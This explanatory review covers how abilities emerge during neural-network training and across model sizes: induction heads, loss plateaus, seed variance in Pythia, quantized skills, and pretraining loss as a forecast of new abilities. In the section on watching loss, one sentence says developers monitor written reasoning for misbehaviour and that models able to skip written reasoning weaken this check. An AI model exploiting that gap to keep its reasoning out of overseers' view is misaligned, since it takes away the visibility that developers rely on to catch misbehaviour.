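In Reddy's network, learning an easier strategy first helped the induction circuit form. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) found a case where an easier strategy seems to interfere instead.

They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. Every sequence had its own random probabilities, so the network had to estimate them from what it had read so far. With $k$ possible symbols, the best estimate of the probability that $j$ comes after $i$ is approximately

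$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k},$$

where $N_i$ is the number of times that $i$ has already been followed by another symbol, and $c_{ij}$ is the number of times that symbol was $j$. If there are two symbols, A and B, and B has followed 8 of the 10 earlier As, the chance of another B after the next A is 9/12, or 75%. An induction head can do this counting if it spreads its attention over all the earlier matches.

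The networks learned in stages. At first they gave every symbol the same probability. The loss then dropped quickly as they learned to predict whichever symbols were common in the sequence, ignoring the order. After a long plateau with only slight improvement, it dropped quickly again as they learned to count pairs. Networks with one layer never got past the plateau, even with eight times as much training. Across ten seeds, the stages came in the same order but at different times. When each symbol depended on the previous two, a larger network went through four stages instead of three.

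To find out whether the intermediate solution helped, Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that knowing which symbols were common was useless. The networks then learned to count pairs much sooner, without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of data.

Their analysis of a simplified network suggests why. The first training step moves the second layer towards the right solution, but it moves the first layer towards looking at the current symbol instead of the previous one, which favours counting single symbols. The first layer receives a useful correction only once the second has begun to improve. The evidence that the second layer learns first is less clear in full transformers.

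This result and Reddy's are compatible. In Reddy's task, guessing among the labels in the sequence trains the output stage, which the final circuit also needs. In the Markov chain task, the intermediate solution moves the first layer in the wrong direction. A partial solution can therefore either help the final circuit form or delay it, and the network's accuracy during the plateau doesn't show which.

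The simplified network also revealed an unexpected early sign of the second drop in the loss. As its first layer learns to look back one symbol, it also develops a tendency to look back three, five and other odd numbers of symbols, which doesn't help with the task. Edelman and colleagues found the same pattern in full transformers shortly before the drop. The pattern comes from the mathematics of Markov chains with randomly chosen probabilities, so there is no reason to expect it in a model trained on ordinary text.

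### What moves during a plateau

On some tasks, the correct attention pattern grows visibly before the loss drops. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to add neighbouring numbers modulo 17. The network reads 16 numbers and must repeat the first, then give the sum of each consecutive pair. If the sequence starts 3, 5, 16, the answer starts 3, 8, 4. Every training step used new examples.

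The right attention pattern is obvious for this task, since each answer depends on only one or two of the inputs. The researchers measured how much of the network's attention was in the right places:

$$\frac{\text{total attention on the relevant inputs}}{\text{total attention on all tokens}}.$$

This share rose gradually from almost zero to about 0.8 during training. Between steps 50 and 150, it increased noticeably while the loss hardly fell. On this task, attention therefore changed earlier and more smoothly than the behaviour, as a progress measure should.

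Gopalani and Hu also tested whether slow learning of attention causes the plateau. Multiplying the attention on the relevant inputs by 10 from the start made the network learn faster, while multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau last much longer. A new network given the attention weights and embeddings from a trained one had no significant plateau. The plateau remained when the new network was given only the trained MLP, or only the trained embeddings and output weights. Slow learning of attention was therefore the main cause of the delay.

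Large language models depend on attention in a similar way. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) made an ability appear one checkpoint early in Pythia models by copying in attention patterns from the next checkpoint.

The number of layers involved may explain why this rise is gradual and the one in Reddy's network is sudden. Adding neighbours takes one attention layer, which can improve without depending on another, whereas an induction head is useless until a head in an earlier layer has started to work. The choice of measure may also matter. In an earlier study of transformers that fill in missing matrix entries, *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) compared attention before and after a sudden drop in the loss and found that heads had changed to recognisable patterns. Such a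 comparison can't show how gradually the heads changed.

Gopalani and Hu found two other signs that, unlike the attention measure, don't require knowing where the network should attend. Within about 50 steps, the network began to repeat itself, with about 80% of its outputs matching the next one. Its internal representations of different positions also became nearly identical, with an average similarity of about 0.95, where 1 would mean they all pointed in the same direction. Both measures then fell during the plateau as attention improved.

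They found the same repetition and similarity early in the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo, another family of openly released language models. That makes these signs more practical to monitor than a task's ideal attention pattern. But no one could tell from a fall in general repetitiveness which ability was about to appear, and in large models these signs occur at the beginning of training, whereas many abilities of interest appear later.

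### Grammar in BERT

BERT is a language model that predicts words hidden in a text, using the words on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds ugly nests", for example, one head might connect "nests" to "ugly" and another to "builds". *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) tracks this attention pattern through three training runs.

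They measured the pattern by using attention to guess which word each word depends on grammatically, and counting how often the guesses were right. To measure BERT's grammatical ability, they gave it pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the correct one.

The loss fell steeply between about step 20,000 and step 30,000. The attention pattern appeared at the start of this drop and soon levelled off. The loss continued to fall, and grammatical ability improved sharply only after that. The internal change therefore came before the improvement in grammar, but it was abrupt and did not come before the drop in the loss.

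Chen and colleagues dated each change by looking for the time $t$ at which a measurement $f$ accelerated most:

$$\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big].$$

In their example, $\Delta$ is 5,000 steps, with checkpoints 10,000 steps apart on either side of the date. This method can establish the order of two changes that are far enough apart, but not whether a change that looks abrupt at this spacing would look gradual with more closely spaced checkpoints. The jumps remained when the researchers used continuous scores, so right-or-wrong grading did not create them.

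They then added a penalty to the training loss whenever BERT attended to a word's grammatical neighbours. With the penalty in place throughout training, the attention pattern did not form and BERT's grammatical ability did not jump. This shows that the pattern was necessary for learning, which removing heads from a finished model cannot show. However, attention between grammatical neighbours probably serves other purposes too, and the penalty would have suppressed those as well.

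A model with a stronger attention pattern is not necessarily better at grammar. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the strength of the pattern and the model's abilities across training runs with different seeds. When they rewarded the pattern instead of penalising it, the loss improved early in training but ended up worse. Grammatical ability also began to improve before the pattern had finished developing, which suggests that the pattern only needs to reach a certain level to support it.

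When the penalty suppressed the pattern, the loss dropped sharply earlier in training, at about 6,000 steps, and the model briefly did better than ordinary BERT. The researchers concluded that the grammatical pattern normally competes with another useful strategy, which they did not identify.

They tried to get the benefit of both by applying the penalty only at the beginning of training. Removing it after 3,000 steps produced a model that still outperformed ordinary BERT at 100,000 steps, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Keeping the penalty on past the earlier drop did lasting damage to both the attention pattern and performance. Removing it during that drop gave the worst results.

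## Why do abilities jump between one model size and the next?

A jump between model sizes is a difference between separately trained networks, whereas the induction heads and grammar heads in the previous experiments formed inside one network as it trained. The two kinds of jump may still be connected. If an ability appears abruptly at some point in training, and larger networks tend to reach that point sooner, many small networks will finish training without the ability that the large ones have.

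### One run at each size

Zhao and colleagues trained networks to do addition, and whether a network succeeded depended on the random seed. They argue that many jumps in ability between model sizes come from a gradual change in the odds of success.

Suppose someone trains ten networks at each of three sizes, and 2, 6 and 10 of them learn a task. If a network scores 100% when it has learned the task and 0% when it has not, the average score rises from 20% to 60% to 100%, although no single network scores anything in between. Someone who trains only one network at each size will see one of four results:

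| Small | Medium | Large | Probability | What the graph shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | 48% | A jump between small and medium |
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | 32% | A jump between medium and large |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | 12% | No change |
| Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | 8% | A dip |

There is an 80% chance of seeing a single jump from 0% to 100%, and none of the four graphs shows the gradual rise.

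Zhao and colleagues found real examples of this in a second task, in which a transformer counts from one number to another. Accuracy jumped between sizes when they followed one seed number, but rose in nearly a straight line when they followed another. The seed number itself doesn't explain the difference, because the same number produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes.

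In the counting task, researchers trained 250 networks at each size to count sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. As the networks got wider, average accuracy fell before it rose. The successful networks kept improving with width, but over part of the range fewer networks succeeded. This could explain some of the cases where language models get worse at a task before getting better as they grow, though checking would require training many large models.

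### Why some runs fail

A failed run may need more training, or it may have settled on a different solution. Zhao and colleagues show the second possibility most clearly with a grammar task, in which small transformers turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the right question begins with "Does", the verb of the main clause. A cruder rule moves whichever auxiliary verb comes first and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules work on every question in the training data, so only the test sentences show which one a network has learned.

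The larger networks also applied a rule more consistently, whether it was the right one or the wrong one. With three layers, the 80 networks formed a single group around 70% accuracy, and few applied either rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100%, but some had learned the wrong rule and scored 0%.

In the experiment with partly reset language models, models in the lower group scored close to 0% on the multiple-choice exam, well below guessing, because they did not answer in the required format. The split between the two groups therefore mostly reflects whether a model had learned the format, and is weak evidence of differences in knowledge or reasoning. The loss on the training text varied smoothly across the same 80 runs, without separate groups.

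### Repeated runs of Pythia

Training a language model from scratch many times is affordable only at small sizes. Most of the evidence comes from Pythia, a suite of models that the research group EleutherAI released for studies of this kind. It contains ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on about 300 billion tokens from the same collection of text. Each model has 154 checkpoints, which are close together at first and then 1,000 steps apart until training ends at step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens.

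The original suite has one run of each model. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more runs for each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run's seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the data, so these runs cannot show which of the two causes a difference.

Average accuracy varied little between seeds, except in two runs with 410 million parameters, whose loss spiked during training and whose scores then dropped. Individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues compared answers to science questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Runs of the same size ended with a kappa of about 0.5. If models spread their answers evenly over four options, two runs with this kappa would give the same answer to about 63% of the questions. Models with similar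 average accuracy can therefore differ a lot in what they can do.

Results from other models are mixed on how much scores vary between random seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied strongly across eight seeds in models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when every run read the data in the same order. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average score over several benchmarks was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds, although the score on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points.

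### Abilities that appear at random moments

Baherwani and colleagues used ten Pythia runs at each of the five smaller sizes to find out when four abilities appear: repeating a string of tokens, completing a word that had occurred earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and choosing "Mary" in the sentence about John and Mary. They tested each ability with a single prompt. They counted a model as having an ability if the correct token was its top prediction at the end of training, then searched for the earliest checkpoint at which this was true.

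Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the string, but all ten runs at each size did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size learned it at very different times, but larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

This gives a simple account of how jumps during training become jumps between sizes. Let $F_N(t)$ be the share of seeds in which a model with $N$ parameters has the ability by step $t$. If training stops at step $T$, the chance that a single run ends up with the ability is

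$$F_N(T).$$

When larger models learn earlier on average, this chance rises with $N$. In the example with ten seeds, it was 0.2, 0.6 and 1. If this account is right, some failed runs would succeed with more training, though probably not on the grammar task, where the failed networks had learned a different rule.

These jumps appear in probability, which is a continuous measure, so right-or-wrong scoring cannot explain them. Progress could still have been happening during the flat stretch before a jump, because a probability can grow a hundredfold, from 0.00001 to 0.001, and still be very small. The checkpoints are also about 2 billion tokens apart, so a rise that took 900 steps would look the same as one that took ten.

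An ability can improve more gradually than performance on a single prompt suggests. Baherwani and colleagues found that performance on different prompts for the same task jumped at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually. At 410 million parameters, all ten runs solved the main repetition prompt, but only seven solved every repetition prompt tested. Ten seeds also give only a rough estimate of the odds of success, since six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

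### Copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the last checkpoint before each jump with the first one after it. A head's output is $SV$, where $S$ stands for its attention weights and $V$ for the values it copies. They gave the prompt to the later checkpoint, recorded its attention weights $S'$, and then ran the earlier checkpoint with one head using the new weights:

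$$SV \;\to\; S'V.$$

They did this for each head separately and picked the 16 that most raised the probability of the correct token. Replacing the attention weights of all 16 together recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance, and replacing fewer recovered less. In the repetition task, one of the important heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to copy, much as in an induction circuit.

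The rest of the patched model, including the MLPs and the values that the heads copied, came from before the jump. Those parts already mostly worked once the attention was right. So some of what the ability required was in place at least one checkpoint before the behaviour changed, which is a form of hidden progress.

The experiment is weaker evidence that attention was the only thing limiting the model. On the John and Mary prompt, one head attended strongly to "John" before the jump and mostly to "Mary" afterwards. The whole task is to choose between the names, so copying that pattern into the earlier model comes close to giving it the answer. The researchers also chose the 16 heads using the same prompt on which they measured the improvement. The heads do seem to have a more general role, though, because the 16 chosen for one repetition prompt included an average of six of those chosen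 for another, whereas a random choice would give one or two.

### Why some attention patterns are hard to learn

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained transformers on artificial tasks that have one. In the linear-map task, the network reads 16 random bits and must produce 16 new ones. Each new bit is the answer to a separate hidden-bits problem and indicates whether the number of 1s among three of the input bits is odd or even. The network can solve all 16 problems by learning which three bits to attend to for each one.

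A one-layer transformer learned its output bits one at a time. The overall loss had long plateaus and sharp drops, and each drop came from a single bit. During one drop that the researchers examined closely, two attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to attending to the right bits. The order and timing of the drops varied with the random seed.

When the researchers raised the attention scores of the correct bits from the start, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. On a harder version with eight relevant bits per answer, networks made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without this help and solved the task in under 1,000 steps with it. Learning which bits to attend to was therefore the main obstacle on this task. Attention changed as sharply as the loss, but the researchers did not track how far individual weights had moved, the measure that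 Barak and colleagues had used to find gradual progress on hidden bits.

Longer inputs made patterns much harder to find. The network could learn any version of the task with 8 input bits, but with 32 it almost always failed to learn within 10,000 steps unless each answer depended on just one bit or on all of them. Longer inputs also hindered learning in a task based on cellular automata, in which each cell's next value depends on three neighbouring cells. Adding cells did not make the pattern more complex, but it lengthened the plateau, and with 512 cells the network learned nothing in 10,000 steps. When the researchers gave it the right attention pattern, it left the plateau after about 100 steps.

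Networks with more attention heads did better on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a useful pattern independently, so having more heads improves the chance that one finds it. If each of $H$ heads has a chance $q$ of finding the pattern in time, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-q)^H.$$

With a made-up $q$ of 5%, the formula gives 34% for 8 heads, 56% for 16 and 96% for 64. That would explain why larger models are more likely to succeed but not certain to. The formula is only a rough guide, because real heads are not independent and some abilities need several heads to learn complementary patterns.

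Adding layers made the linear-map task harder, and networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to solve it within 10,000 steps. The two artificial tasks also depend on fixed positions, whereas an induction head has to attend to a different position in each text. It is unknown whether the same explanation holds for more complex abilities or for models above a billion parameters.

### The same circuits at different sizes

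The finding that larger models learn earlier holds only up to a certain size. In Tigges and colleagues' comparison of Pythia models, those with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the John and Mary task fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it about as slowly as the one with 160 million. Baherwani and colleagues tested models only up to 410 million parameters, so the two results are compatible. Tigges and colleagues compared only one run at each size, so the largest models' slower learning might be due to chance.

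Tigges and colleagues looked for the attention heads behind this task, such as name-mover heads, which find the correct name and copy it. In models of different sizes, these heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion training tokens, at the same time as the ability or slightly before it. In the model with 160 million parameters, one name-mover head formed after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped doing this job at 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, and performance stayed steady.

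The overall method hardly changed after the circuit had formed. At successive checkpoints, the researchers measured how much of the model's performance depended on each main connection in the circuit, and the results stayed stable. They were also similar in models up to 2.8 billion parameters, although larger models used more components for the same task. If a small model has an ability, studying it can therefore show what kind of circuit to look for in a larger model, but not which heads will form it.

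The timing is even more regular for simpler components. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured attention to the previous token in nine seeds of four small Pythia models. In nearly every run, a head specialising in this appeared around step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens). In larger models, the head appeared somewhat earlier and its attention to the previous token rose more steeply. The layer where it formed varied more than the timing did.

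Trott found regular timing and Baherwani and colleagues found random timing in the same family of models. The results probably differ because attending to the previous token helps with almost any text, so every training step pushes the model towards it. When an ability needs several attention heads to work together and helps with only a few passages, its timing depends more on chance.

### How many small jumps can add up to a smooth loss

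If models learn skills abruptly, their overall loss might be expected to fall in steps. Instead, it falls smoothly as models grow, roughly following a power law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain this by assuming that models learn a long list of separate skills, each of which a model either has or lacks. They call these skills quanta. Models learn the most frequently useful skills first, and the share of predictions that need the $k$th skill follows a power law:

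$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly the skills become rarer and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that learning a skill lowers the loss from $b$ to $a$ on the predictions that need it. A model that has learned the first $n$ skills then has an average loss of about

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

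If every skill uses the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the model's size $N$, and the part of the loss above $a$ shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. The model still learns each skill in a single jump, but the later jumps are too small to see in the average loss.

Michaud and colleagues showed this with a dataset of 500 different hidden-bits problems, using an $\alpha$ of 0.4. The most common problem made up about 35% of the examples, the tenth 1.4% and the hundredth 0.05%. Suddenly solving the hundredth problem would therefore lower a network's average loss by only about 0.05% of the starting value. The loss on individual problems dropped abruptly at different times and different network sizes, while the average fell smoothly.

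In this model, scores on a test that depends on one skill jump at the size where models learn that skill, while scores on a test that depends on many skills rise gradually if those skills are far apart on the list. Someone who knew how often a skill was useful in the training text could estimate when it would appear.

The evidence from language models is less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of several Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. They estimated an $\alpha$ of 0.083, so a tenfold increase in size reduces the part of the loss above $a$ by about 17%. The loss dropped at one size for some tokens, but for most it improved over several sizes, which the researchers attribute to predictions that depend on several skills. However, enough small jumps can approximate any smooth curve, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler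 explanation. They also note that the sharp drops might be noise, because they had only one run at each size.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tried to find the skills directly by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how training on each would change the weights of the smallest model. Many groups were coherent, such as one for continuing a numerical sequence. From the largest group to the smallest, sizes fell roughly as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but is only weak evidence for it.

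The model also predicts that networks of different sizes should learn a skill from the same amount of text, if learning time depends only on how often the skill is useful. Tigges and colleagues see their results as support for this. But Baherwani and colleagues found that larger networks learned to continue numbered lists earlier and that the timing varied between seeds. Frequency alone doesn't explain either finding. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with more training steps.

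*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar power law of subtasks from a mathematical model of the data, but suggests that networks learn many of the subtasks gradually and in parallel. If so, a smooth loss curve need not be made up of sudden jumps, even if the skills are distinct.

### Searching a smooth loss for hidden jumps

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for jumps without deciding beforehand which skills to test. They followed the loss on each token separately, because tokens that need different skills may improve at different times. They also divided each change in loss among different directions in which the weights moved, because one token may need several skills. If the weights move from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, the change in the loss on example $x$ due to movement in direction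 $b$ is roughly

$$\big(b\cdot\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\big)\,\big(b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\big).$$

The first factor is how steeply the loss changes in that direction, and the second is how far the weights moved along it. The researchers added a correction for curvature, summed these changes over training, and grouped tokens whose curves had similar shapes.

They tested the method on a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digits of the answer but did not isolate the skill of carrying a 1, since only 51% of the tokens in the best group involved a carry. When they split the loss by direction, the best group reached 97%.

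In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. For some groups, the same change in the weights had opposite effects. It lowered the loss on noun phrases that rename the noun before them but raised it on similar phrases in lists. These effects partly cancel in the average loss, which is another way a smooth loss can hide what a network is learning.

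The method is better at finding separate skills than at showing that a network learns them suddenly. In the addition experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues report hidden breakthroughs in 36% of the groups, and none when they used ordinary loss curves. They date a breakthrough as the BERT study did, by the moment of greatest acceleration, and count it as hidden if that moment comes, on average, after the overall loss has levelled off. Even a very gradual curve has such a moment, so the 36% is the share of groups that changed late, whether or not they changed abruptly. Some individual curves do look abrupt, but the researchers could see this because they measured their small models every 20 steps. Pythia's checkpoints are 50 times further apart for most of training, so the method would have far fewer measurements to use.

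## Does pretraining loss show when new abilities will appear?

A smooth average loss can hide many separate jumps, but it could still help forecast new abilities if each one appeared at a particular level of loss. A developer would then need to know only those levels and how fast the loss was falling.

Pretraining loss is a language model's cross-entropy averaged over the tokens of a text, usually one held back from training. Developers measure it before any later training, such as training to follow instructions. It is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that the loss measures next-token prediction rather than success at tasks, but still tracks how good models seem in practice.

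### Models with equal loss

Some early evidence came from OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Researchers compared checkpoints with the same perplexity from models of different sizes. The loss was falling fastest on a similar subset of tokens in every model. On the other tokens, it had stalled, or had fallen, risen and fallen again. The models' scores on multiple-choice tasks also depended more on perplexity than on size.

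*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models that differed in both size and amount of training text. Models with the same pretraining loss performed alike on a range of tasks. On some tasks, models improved beyond guessing only after their loss fell below a certain value. This threshold also appeared under the Brier score, which is continuous, so right-or-wrong grading had not created it. Du and colleagues therefore propose defining emergent abilities by loss instead of model size.

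Their evidence is stronger than a threshold in a single series of models would be. Suppose each new model has a lower loss than the last, and the fifth can solve a puzzle that the first four could not. Some level of loss will separate the fifth model from the others even if loss has nothing to do with the puzzle, and so will release date. But if a small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on less both gain an ability at the same loss, neither size nor the amount of text can explain the timing by itself.

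The models in this comparison used the same collection of text, the same tokens and the same basic design. If any of these differs between models, equal loss may not mean equal ability.

### Loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

Leading developers rarely publish the loss of their models, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, did so in November 2026 for models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that tracking progress on compression is the key to understanding advances in AI. Compression and prediction are mathematically equivalent, because a text takes fewer bits to store when a model assigns it a higher probability. A model with GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 needs 1.43 bits per token, and one with a loss of 0.76 needs 1.10.

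Pachocki connects levels of loss with abilities. In the table, the middle column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model with that loss gives to the correct tokens:

| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

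Small differences in average loss compound over a long text. Lowering the average loss on a 100-token passage from 0.99 to 0.76 makes the whole passage about ten billion times as probable.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. This factor is uncertain, with a range of roughly 4 to 10.

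The acceleration shows that the loss itself can be hard to forecast. At the earlier rate, OpenAI would have taken almost seven years, until about 2030, to get from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76, but it got there in 2026.

Part of the bend might come from the measurement. OpenAI used a small held-out set of its own code, and newer models train more heavily on code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the curve may not correct for this.

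How a model divides text into tokens affects its loss, because the loss is an average per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token.

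Anthropic published its own curve in December, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents as a reply to OpenAI. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 lists the values in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The loss was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025. It then fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. The heights of the two companies' curves aren't comparable because the companies use different data and units, but both curves became steeper in 2026.

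### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a general measure of ability mainly because most of today's models go through a second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results on tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage.

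OpenAI's models show how much can change there. The ability score in this table is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Several gains in score could not be seen from the loss alone. Both o1 and o3 are reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The score rose by 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's three Sonnet models with a loss of 0.279 scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

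Improvements in loss and in ability have even sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on most of its measures accelerated around when reasoning models arrived, though an index based on a coding test with only five attempts per task showed no acceleration. OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in that period. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have similar pretraining losses. In 2026 the loss began to fall about seven times as fast, but 机器之心, citing METR's analysis, reports that ECI scores did not speed up nearly as much.

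A study of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, puts a number on the gains that come from outside pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of the base model behind each one on text published after all the models' training data ended, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted

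$$\text{ECI} \approx a - bL + ct,$$

where $t$ is the release date and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores. The value of $c$ is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0, so two models with equal loss released a year apart would typically differ by about 7 points. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Ability at a fixed loss therefore grew about 52% as fast as the frontier, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

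Ivanov got much the same result with code, web text and a mixture of other sources, which weakens the objection about OpenAI's use of code. He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. The release date in his formula stands for every improvement apart from pretraining loss, so it cannot show how much was due to reinforcement learning.

If the estimate is roughly right, loss thresholds shift as developers get better at the later stages of training. An ability that needs a certain loss this year may appear at a higher loss next year. The thresholds that Du and colleagues found can still be correct for base models with the same training data and design.

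### The case for watching loss

Loss still has advantages over benchmarks. A benchmark stops being informative when models score close to 100%, but loss can keep falling for a long time. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, without first deciding which abilities to test. Pachocki sees measuring loss as a way to get early warning of abilities that have no test yet.

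Small experiments can predict the loss of larger training runs, at least while the training method stays the same. In one set of 104 models, researchers predicted the loss of two larger runs from experiments that used a three-hundredth of the computation. They then used a power law to relate perplexity to the average error over a set of tasks.

Anthropic's recent models also provide some support. Loss and ability scores are public for seven models from June to November 2026, four released and three internal, and their correlation is about −0.95. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because loss fell and scores rose over time while other parts of training also improved. An internal model from August also breaks the pattern, since it had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower score (175.8 against 177.4).

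Loss may be most informative about what a model can do without reasoning at length. OpenAI found that as its models' loss fell, they could do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. This ability matters for safety because developers monitor written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which is harder when a model does not need to write its reasoning down.

Predicting overall benchmark scores may not require loss, though. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted scores directly from the training budget. With a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks and extrapolated better than the previous approach. But a power law fitted to steady improvement is of little use when every smaller model is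 still guessing, which is the case that matters most for sudden abilities.

The link between loss and ability could also weaken if developers agreed to limits on loss, as Pachocki proposes. Kaplan also points out that developers could make the measured loss worse with almost no harm to the finished product, for instance by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining. He adds that they would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, whose effects the loss does not measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of a misleading loss. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable but still have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero.

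### Why a level found afterwards is not a forecast

Predicting when an ability will appear requires knowing how fast the loss will fall, at what loss the ability will appear, and what later training will add. OpenAI's curve gives some information about how fast the loss will fall. The loss levels that Pachocki lists come from looking back at models that already had the abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, responded that nobody had predicted where on the curve each ability would appear.

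These levels also come from a single series of models, so they have the same problem as the puzzle that only the fifth model can solve. As the loss of OpenAI's models fell, their size, design, data and later training also changed. A model with a loss of about 0.76 produced the results in mathematics, but another model with the same loss might not, and a model with a loss of 0.80 might have produced them with better reinforcement learning. The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 suggests that such differences can be large.

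A developer might find a threshold in advance by training a small model on a great deal of text until it reaches the loss planned for a larger one, then testing its abilities. This would work only if models with equal loss have equal abilities, as Du and colleagues report, and if the small model can reach that loss. A frontier model is usually the first to reach its loss, so there is no smaller model at that loss to test. The developer would then need another way to reveal the ability early, such as fine-tuning weaker models on the task.

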